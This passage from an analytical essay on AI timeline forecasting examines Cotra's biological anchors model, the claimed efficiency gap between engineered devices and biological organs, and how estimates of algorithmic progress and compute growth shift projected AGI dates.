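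The theory also applies only to measures on which both natural selection and engineers favour better designs. Energy use in dialysis is a poor fit because manufacturers have little reason to save power. Build cost fits better because manufacturers compete on price, and an animal that can grow on less food is more likely to leave offspring. The gap is also most uniform on build cost. This is probably the best evidence for the theory, although Christiano's conversion of prices into energy weakens that evidence.

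### Shah's doubts about the evidence

Shah presented the theory as something its supporters would have to work out and test. In the same thread he defended Cotra's forecast as better than the alternatives, while conceding that its method was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". He worried about the assumption that the gap between natural and artificial designs is about the same in different fields at any given time. He thought the evidence for it was limited and fragile.

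He wanted supporters to specify which measures the claim covers, because it obviously can't cover all of them. He didn't think he could repeat Christiano's analysis and be sure he was choosing measures the same way. The choice can reverse the result. For example, solar panels beat plants on one of Christiano's measures but lose badly on another.

Shah also asked for more precise estimates and more cases. Many of the figures come from rough arguments that are probably right to within an order of magnitude. He considered that reasonable for a first attempt but was still uncomfortable with it. The recalculations support his concern, since measurements of the kidney's energy use moved that gap by about 1 OOM, and correcting the mass and energy content of leaves moved another by about 1.5. Errors of this size could easily create or hide a pattern among nine rows.

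Scott Alexander relied on a weaker assumption, that natural and artificial efficiencies usually lie within a few OOM of each other. Shah quoted this with approval, and defended this kind of reasoning by saying that people had tried it on cases with known answers and it "kinda sorta works". The table supports the assumption for energy used in operation, where the central figures are all within about 3 OOM, but not for build cost, where the gap reaches five OOM.

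Even the weaker assumption depends on choosing suitable measures. In setting out the case against biological comparisons, Astral Codex Ten mentions telescopes, which form images the same way as the lens of an eye but differ from it by so many orders of magnitude that comparing them seems pointless. A telescope with a 10-metre mirror collects about two million times as much light as a 7-millimetre pupil, which puts engineers 6.3 OOM ahead. But cameras are about 3 OOM behind the eye on a measure that combines sharpness, speed and power.

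Another participant in the thread argued that such a shaky argument should hardly change anyone's beliefs, because people could find equally shaky ones for almost any date. Shah replied that by "crazy" he had meant that the claim clashes with intuition and has little written support. He gave the approach a "medium" probability of being a good way to think about the subject in general. He also thought someone with almost no information to start with can reasonably learn a lot from an error-prone argument. His reply doesn't depend on the gap being constant. Cotra didn't apply a constant gap either, since the efficiency factors in her report range from about 10 to 1,000, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*.

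### Whether the gap was the same at other dates

Shah suggested repeating the comparison for earlier years, such as 2000 or 1950. Organs barely change over a few decades, so if the gap is always about the same in every field, engineers must be improving at about the same rate in every field. Christiano's notes include enough history for a rough test, with comparisons running to about 2018.

| Device and measure | Period | Improvement | Per decade |
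|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, FLOP per joule | 2000–2017 | 3–3.8 OOM | 1.8–2.2 OOM |
| Cameras, price per pixel | 1991–2018 | 3.8 OOM | 1.4 OOM |
| Cameras, raw performance | Early 1990s–2018 | 1–2 OOM | 0.4–0.8 OOM |
| Solar panels, price | 1960s–2018 | 2 OOM | 0.4 OOM |
| New jet aircraft, fuel per tonne-kilometre | 1960–2008 | 0.3 OOM | 0.06 OOM |

The figure for processors starts from a Celeron, an ordinary computer chip of 2000 that performed 500 million FLOP/s on 20 watts:

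5 × 10^8 FLOP/s ÷ 20 W = 2.5 × 10^7 FLOP per joule

According to Christiano's figures, a V100 performs 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, 3.8 orders of magnitude more. He thought the real improvement was closer to 3, and that the gap in manufacturing cost had narrowed by a similar amount.

Adding those 3 OOM to his best guess of 1.5 OOM for the V100 makes chips in 2000 about 4.5 OOM less energy-efficient than the brain. Without any of his adjustments, the gap was 6.3 OOM. A table like his made in 2000 would therefore have shown a gap much larger than his typical 2 to 3 OOM. The gap later narrowed to that range, and his adjusted figure for the V100 is already below it.

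Jets took almost half a century to improve by 0.3 OOM, while chips did so in less than two years. If the two had been equally far behind nature in 2000, their gaps would have differed by about 3 OOM by 2017. Cameras also improved more slowly than chips. Christiano noticed that no camera made between 2003 and 2008 decisively beat the 2003 Atmel sensor, while he thought chips gained about 1 OOM every five years. The gap can't have stayed equal across all these fields, so any agreement between them around 2018 was partly a coincidence of timing.

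Supporters of the search theory could answer that chips improved faster because companies put far more effort into them. This is plausible, but the theory would then no longer predict a common gap. A forecaster would need to know how much effort has gone into AI compared with artificial kidneys or cameras, and how much a given amount of effort improves each.

Progress may also be faster where engineers start further behind. Chips started several orders of magnitude (OOM) behind the brain and improved quickly, while aircraft started less than 1 OOM behind a gliding albatross and soon slowed down. Mature devices would then tend to be fairly close to nature because their fastest progress is over, so the gaps for today's artificial hearts and aircraft would be too optimistic as estimates for the first AGI. Cameras fit this pattern less well, because they seem to have stalled for five years while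 still about 3 OOM behind.

### Designs that evolution can't reach

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that living things are "nowhere near" the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength, because natural selection can't reach many good designs.

Natural selection works slowly, which is part of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a mutation which improves reproduction by 3%, an unusually large benefit, has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and takes 768 generations on average when it does.

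Selection also can't easily make several changes at once. If a useful design needs five genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 has all five. Unless each gene is useful separately, the design helps too few individuals for it to spread. This may explain why freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules. The same limit affects materials. Weak forces hold folded proteins in shape, which makes proteins much weaker than steel or diamond but lets small mutations produce slightly different versions that still work.

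If this account is right, a single measure of search effort leaves out the fact that engineers and evolution have explored different kinds of design more than different shares of the same designs. Engineers should do well where the best solution requires a large change in design, as with wheels and metal, and evolution where many small improvements add up. Transistors switch tens of millions of times (more than 7 OOM) faster than the fastest neurons, yet the brain compares well on FLOP per joule. It would be surprising if such different strengths produced the same gap in every field.

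The argument does imply that nature's present lead doesn't limit what engineers can achieve, so engineers who are 3 OOM behind an eye today may one day overtake it. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers may be unable to build a physically possible design. They describe Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell that stores oxygen at high pressure inside a diamond-like shell. By his calculations, it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the tissues as the same volume of natural cells. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect his exact design would run into problems. His calculation suggests that natural red blood cells could be improved on by 2.4 OOM, but the first working substitute for blood could still be much worse than blood.

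Their general claim is also too broad. The heart is within one order of magnitude of the minimum energy for pumping blood, and *If Anyone Builds It* itself describes nature's three molecular wheels as extremely efficient. Cannell and his critics dispute how far the brain is from the limit.

### Whether software should follow the pattern

The largest and most consistent gap in the table is in build cost. A factory has to make every dialysis machine and a body has to grow every kidney, but a company can copy trained software for almost nothing. The closest equivalent to building is training, which developers do once for all the copies. If training took 100,000 times as much computation as one person's upbringing, the computation per copy would match the human level once there were 100,000 copies. A large gap in training would still delay AGI, because somebody has to pay for the first copy,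 but it wouldn't make each additional copy expensive.

Much of the gap in energy use between machines and organs comes from physical losses. Dialysis machines heat water, and robots' motors lose energy as heat. A program's physical losses all occur in the chip, and FLOP per joule already includes them. Only the part of the gap that comes from poor design could carry over to performance per FLOP, and nobody has separated that part from the rest.

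The search theory may still fit software best. The number of possible programs is enormous, and no known limit is close to what the brain achieves. Physics gives a minimum energy for pumping a litre of blood, but nobody knows the minimum number of FLOP for understanding a sentence. If the brain is close to that minimum, the gap in operation could end up small, as it did for hearts. Otherwise, engineers have room to do much better or much worse.

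Two features of AI make the theory hard to apply even here. Engineers can study the brain and borrow from it, as they did with artificial neural networks, so their search isn't independent of evolution's. Training also produces most of a modern AI system automatically, adjusting billions of parameters and trying far more variations than the designers of a heart pump could. It is therefore unclear whether a trained model should lag as far behind the brain as a hand-designed machine lags behind an organ.

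Direct comparisons between models and brains are better evidence than comparisons involving kidneys or cameras, because they measure software itself. Here too, the gap depends on what is measured. GPT-3 probably needs fewer FLOP per word than the brain's language areas, but language models need far more words to learn from than a child does. Writing a word is a much narrower task than those AGI must handle, so GPT-3's advantage may not hold for harder tasks. Still, it is a reason not to assume that AGI software will be 1 OOM less efficient than the brain just because five devices are, on average, 1 OOM less efficient in operation than their natural counterparts.

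## What an efficiency gap does to a forecast of AGI

In Cotra's model, software that is a tenth as efficient as the brain needs about 60 times as much compute to train. This delays AGI by roughly two to five years, depending on how quickly companies gain computing power and improve their methods. Her forecast was wrong mostly because she underestimated how fast methods would improve, and the pace of that improvement affects the date more than the size of the gap does.

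### Where the gap enters Cotra's model

Cotra expected a transformative model to use about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 1 OOM more than her figure for the brain. Most of the weight in her forecast went to hypotheses that put this number into a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and H, which she calls the effective horizon, is the number of subjective seconds in each data point. P is the number of parameters. The model has to learn from K × P^α data points. K is a constant, and α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data.

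The number of parameters also depends on F. The network designs of 2020 performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. Cotra thought a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. For simplicity, she set the number of parameters at about a thirtieth of F, or 3 × 10^14.

Suppose each data point lasts 3 × 10^4 subjective seconds, a little over eight hours, and the model needs one data point per parameter, a ratio she uses elsewhere in the report:

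10^16 × (3 × 10^4) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^35 FLOP

This is close to the median of 3 × 10^34 that Epoch AI gives for her hypothesis about medium-length horizons.

If software were as efficient as the brain, F would fall to 10^15 and the number of parameters to 3 × 10^13. The model would need 6.3 times less data and ten times fewer FLOP per second of data, so training would take 63 times less compute. Each OOM of the gap therefore adds 1.8 OOM of training compute, which Cotra rounds to 2. A gap of 2.5 OOM, the middle of Christiano's typical range, adds 4.5 OOM, or a factor of about 30,000.

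The gap has less effect under some of her other hypotheses. The Genome Anchor sets the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, however efficient the software is, so each OOM of gap adds only 1 OOM of training compute. The same is true of the Evolution Anchor, which starts from the roughly 10^41 FLOP that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. These two hypotheses each had 10% of the weight in her forecast, while those that use the full formula together had 65%.

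For the Lifetime Anchor, Cotra instead took the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in a lifetime of a billion seconds and multiplied it by a median factor of 1,000, to get 10^27. She gave the factor a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude. To support the factor, she cited Christiano's figures for manufacturing and the amount of experience AI systems already needed. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 of these lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also thought babies might be born with some grasp of faces, language and physics, which a model would have to learn.

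She also used evidence from other technologies to argue against small models. She thought the Lifetime Anchor could be right if a transformative model needed only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. But its software would then be 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as the brain, which didn't seem to her consistent with how engineered designs compare with nature in other fields.

GPT-3 seems to weaken this argument. It already writes fluently using about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per word, or about 2 × 10^12 per subjective second at normal reading speed. If a model ten times that size were transformative, F would be 2.7 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate, and her formula would give a training requirement of about 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^35.

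### From orders of magnitude to years

Effective compute grows as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The delay that a gap causes is the extra training compute divided by the growth each year, with both in orders of magnitude:

delay in years = (1.8 × gap in OOM) ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that after 2025 algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and spending would double every two years. Together, these would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. Astral Codex Ten gives her expected growth as a factor of 3.6 a year, which may include the faster growth she predicted before 2025. It gives actual growth as a factor of 10.7 a year, based on Epoch AI's later data.

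At 3.6x a year, an efficiency gap of 1 order of magnitude delays AGI by 3.2 years, and a gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude delays it by 8.1 years. At 10.7x a year, the delays are 1.7 and 4.4 years.

A simplified version of the forecast starts from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Reaching 10^35 FLOP therefore requires growth of 12 orders of magnitude. The table shows how the year in which effective compute would reach the required level depends on the efficiency gap and the growth rate.

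| Software compared with the brain | 2.5x a year | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times more efficient | 2037 | 2032 | 2026 |
| Equally efficient | 2046 | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10 times less efficient (Cotra) | 2050 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 300 times less efficient | 2057 | 2046 | 2034 |

Cotra's gap and growth of 2.5x a year give 2050, the same as her published median. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation uses a single horizon length and ignores her probability distributions. In the table, the growth rate affects the date more than the gap does. Replacing Cotra's gap with one of 2.5 OOM delays the date by two to seven years, while going from the slowest growth rate to the fastest brings it forward by 11 to 23.

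Shor's bee comparison moved the median of Cotra's full model by about 15 years, which gives a rough check on the formula. If the comparison changed the gap by 3 or 4 orders of magnitude, the formula gives a move of 14 to 18 years at 2.5x a year.

An efficiency gap delays AGI for longer if effective compute grows more slowly. Cotra assumed that spending on a training run would stop growing at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and that compute prices would level off after falling by 6 OOM. If spending had reached its limit while prices and algorithms each still improved twofold every 2.5 years, effective compute would grow by only 1.7x a year, and a gap of 1 OOM would delay AGI by about 4 years.

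*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* shows how much the growth assumptions can matter. It took the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, from a tournament and put them into Cotra's model. The resulting date was about 2090, 40 years later than hers. Most of the difference came from slower expected growth in spending and a slower fall in the price of computation after 2025.

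The horizon length is even more uncertain than the efficiency gap. Cotra considered values from one subjective second to several years, and Epoch AI gives her full range as 1 to 10^9 seconds. Each OOM of horizon adds 1 OOM of training compute, so this range spans 9 OOM of compute. The efficiency gap would have to vary by 5 OOM to make as much difference.

### A lifetime of brain compute and today's training runs

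Forecasters can also compare training runs directly with the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Lifetimes of brain compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM, from Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

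For learning, the required efficiency in 2025 was therefore about 1/500. A training method could be 500 times less efficient per FLOP than a growing brain and still produce an equally capable mind with Grok 4's compute. The required efficiency would be 1/5 if the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s and 1/50,000 if it runs at 10^13 FLOP/s.

GPT-3 used about 300 times fewer FLOP than a brain per subjective second, so it processed about 100 lifetimes of text with less than a third of a lifetime of brain compute. A model can therefore learn far less from each word than a brain does and still look efficient in total FLOP.

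Grok 4 is also a test of the Lifetime Anchor. Its training compute was half of Cotra's median estimate of 10^27 FLOP, which assumed the methods of 2020, and methods had improved by 2025. If they improved by only 30% a year, Grok 4's training compute was equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods. At the faster rate that Epoch AI measured, it was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP. Both figures are above Cotra's median, yet by 2025 no AI had changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is some evidence that the gap in learning is larger than 3 OOM, although Cotra gave a 50% chance that the requirement was higher than her median.

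### Whether kidneys belong in the calculation

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, raised a different problem in 2026. He pointed out that dialysis machines, solar panels and the V100 had little to do with how good AI algorithms were in 2020, so someone who used most of the same comparisons 20 years earlier or later would have reached a very similar estimate. Alexander reprinted the comment in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everybody, himself included, had missed this.

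Schneider-Joseph quoted Cotra's estimate as about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) worse than the brain, give or take 1. Her training calculation used a gap of only 1 OOM, but his objection applies to either figure. Her model needs the gap for a particular year, because it estimates the training compute needed with 2020 methods and then reduces that amount as methods improve. If algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, training compute falls by 2 to 3 OOM in 20 years. This is equivalent to changing the gap by 1.1 to 1.7 OOM, which is more than the entire gap she used. A comparison too vague to distinguish 2000 from 2020 therefore can't support her figure.

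Cotra did have evidence about 2020 itself, such as her comparisons of image classifiers and AlphaStar with bees. Her supporters could also argue that the comparisons with kidneys and hearts show how far a technology typically lags behind nature when it first becomes useful. That gap would apply to the year AGI arrives, so a forecaster who used it for 2020 and then subtracted decades of algorithmic progress would count much of the same progress twice.

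Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, doubts that nature's efficiency matters much. He argues that an inefficient design is good enough when energy is cheap. The Wright Flyer used more energy than an albatross of the same weight would have, but it flew because petrol supplied enough power.

This is a good argument about running an AGI. Software 100 times less efficient than the brain would need 10^17 FLOP/s. Three DGX B200 servers could supply that at their full rated speed, and their electricity would cost about $2 an hour at Christiano's price. The servers would cost about $1.5 million, or $34 an hour over five years, which is less than many skilled workers earn.

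Cheap energy can make up for the inefficiency of a finished system, but only if developers can afford to train it. Cheap energy helps less with training. At the efficiency of the same servers, 10^35 FLOP would take 4 × 10^22 joules, more than 300 years of the world's current electricity generation. Even if better algorithms cut the energy by a factor of a thousand, one training run would use about four months of the world's electricity.

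Yudkowsky thought the approach would fail, partly because he expected new methods to make its calculations irrelevant. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of his reasoning, AGI would come before 2050 either because existing methods worked quickly or because researchers would have time to invent better ones. An efficiency gap measured for 2020 methods is relevant only to the first possibility. Karnofsky replied that much of Yudkowsky's criticism addressed assumptions about AI development that Cotra hadn't made.

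In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found, but he valued the method more for setting limits on the date than for predicting it. Epoch AI likewise suggests treating the forecast as a "soft upper bound", because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI.

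The efficiency gap a forecaster should assume depends on whether they want the latest or the earliest plausible date for AGI. For the latest date, it is cautious to assume that software will be much less efficient than the brain, since someone may find a better method sooner. For the earliest date, they should assume that software might be more efficient than the brain. Cotra's central figure of 1 OOM makes neither assumption, although she put a wide range of uncertainty around it.

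### Why the forecast looks too late

Cotra's median of 2050 now looks late to many forecasters. She moved it to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed AI to speed up AI research, gave 2043. In his 2026 review, Alexander put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data and projections. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing by 3.6x a year and algorithms were improving by 3.0x a year, for a combined rate of about 10.7x. With these numbers, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2030.

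Alexander blames the late date mainly on too low an estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, though they didn't account for companies training models for longer. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%. If their 3.6x included 1.3x from algorithms, the low estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

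Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months, an improvement of 1.68x a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody could measure progress towards one, whereas researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark. A transformative model might also need advances on several separate problems.

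Her caution explains only part of the error. In the simplified forecast, using 1.68x with her other inputs gives 2044 instead of 2050. Alexander similarly concluded that the study's own rate was already far too slow for leading AI models.

One commenter suspected that a better, faster estimate of algorithmic progress wouldn't have changed Cotra's conclusion, since social pressure might have led her to adjust another input until the date looked reasonable again. He noted that when she shortened her forecast in 2022, she attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion rather than new events. Alexander replied that he found this less likely after looking into it, because she had had so few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. The evidence would have let her set the efficiency gap anywhere from 0 to 3 OOM, but moving the simplified forecast from 2032 back to 2050 at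 10.7x a year would have required a gap of about 11 OOM.

Yudkowsky objected to Alexander's claim that no major change in method had occurred. Recent models improve their answers by reasoning at length before they reply, and developers train them by trial and error to reason well. Yudkowsky said this was the kind of change he had in mind. It keeps existing neural networks but uses computation in a way that Cotra's model didn't include.

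Another critic made a similar point about GPT-5, which probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about 100 times as much as the one before. If reasoning made up the difference, some recent progress came from computation that a forecast of training compute leaves out. A reader who defended Cotra answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

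This dispute also affects how to measure the gap. A model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning before a 100-word answer uses about 100 times as many FLOP per word of its answer as one that answers immediately. If GPT-3 reasoned at that length, its 1.8 OOM advantage over the brain's language areas would become a small disadvantage. Cotra's formula would miss much of the benefit of this reasoning, because training compute depends on how the model learns and not on how long it later reasons.

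Alexander also cites Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Hobbhahn thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the improvement in algorithms and prices, when both were uncertain and could change over time. Hobbhahn also correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. Her forecast gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030.

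### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress still vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post about large language models (LLMs), starts with three estimates that look similar but don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that training efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of running a model improves about threefold a year.

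The post argues that both training estimates are misleading. It attributes much of Epoch AI's result to the transformer, which replaced an older type of network in 2017 and 2018. The transformer's advantage grows with model size. If it was ten times greater for the large models of 2025 than for the small ones of 2018, Epoch AI's method would record a tenfold improvement over those seven years even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

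A forecaster who multiplies Amodei's figure by the growth in chips may count some progress twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the chips may spend more time waiting for data and run at only 40% of their rated speed instead of 60%. If engineers restore the 60%, Amodei might count this as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. But the forecaster has already counted those chips as if they ran at 60%. The post also calls it very hard to believe that progress could be fourfold a year for seven years, which would come to a factor of about 16,000. Amodei may have meant only that progress is that fast now.

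The post estimates that post-transformer improvements to the core learning algorithm amount to less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its author admits to having no experience training language models. The estimate excludes better training data and changes that let models handle longer texts.

The post checks this against nanochat, a small language model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2, a model OpenAI trained in 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. The post suggests how this might break down:

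6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the total is measured, and the individual factors are mostly guesses. The three factors other than hardware multiply to 100, or about 1.9x a year, which is well above Cotra's 1.3x but below Epoch AI's 3.0x. This figure also covers only how cheaply developers can match an old, small model, so it may be weak evidence about progress at the frontier.

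The next table combines each rate with growth of 3.6x a year in physical compute.

| Basis of the estimate | Algorithmic progress a year | Effective compute a year | Delay from a 1 OOM gap | Delay from a 2.5 OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms only | 1.3x | 4.7x | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |
| Nanochat, without hardware | 1.9x | 7x | 2.1 years | 5.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 3.0x | 10.7x | 1.7 years | 4.4 years |
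| Amodei | 4x | 14.4x | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |

The disagreement changes the delay caused by a 1 OOM gap by only about a year, because fast growth in physical compute accounts for much of the progress in every row. It would matter far more if companies stopped adding compute. Better algorithms alone would then have to provide the 1.8 OOM, which would take about 4 years at Epoch AI's rate but 16 at 1.3x a year.

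Algorithms might also improve more slowly if compute stopped growing, because researchers need computers to test new ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. They applied it to AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in their model growth in one must be proportional to growth in the other.

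If effective compute behaves the same way, halving the number of OOM of physical compute that companies add each year would also halve the growth in effective compute. A gap of 2.5 OOM would then delay AGI by almost nine years instead of 4.4, even if Epoch AI is right about how fast algorithms have been improving.
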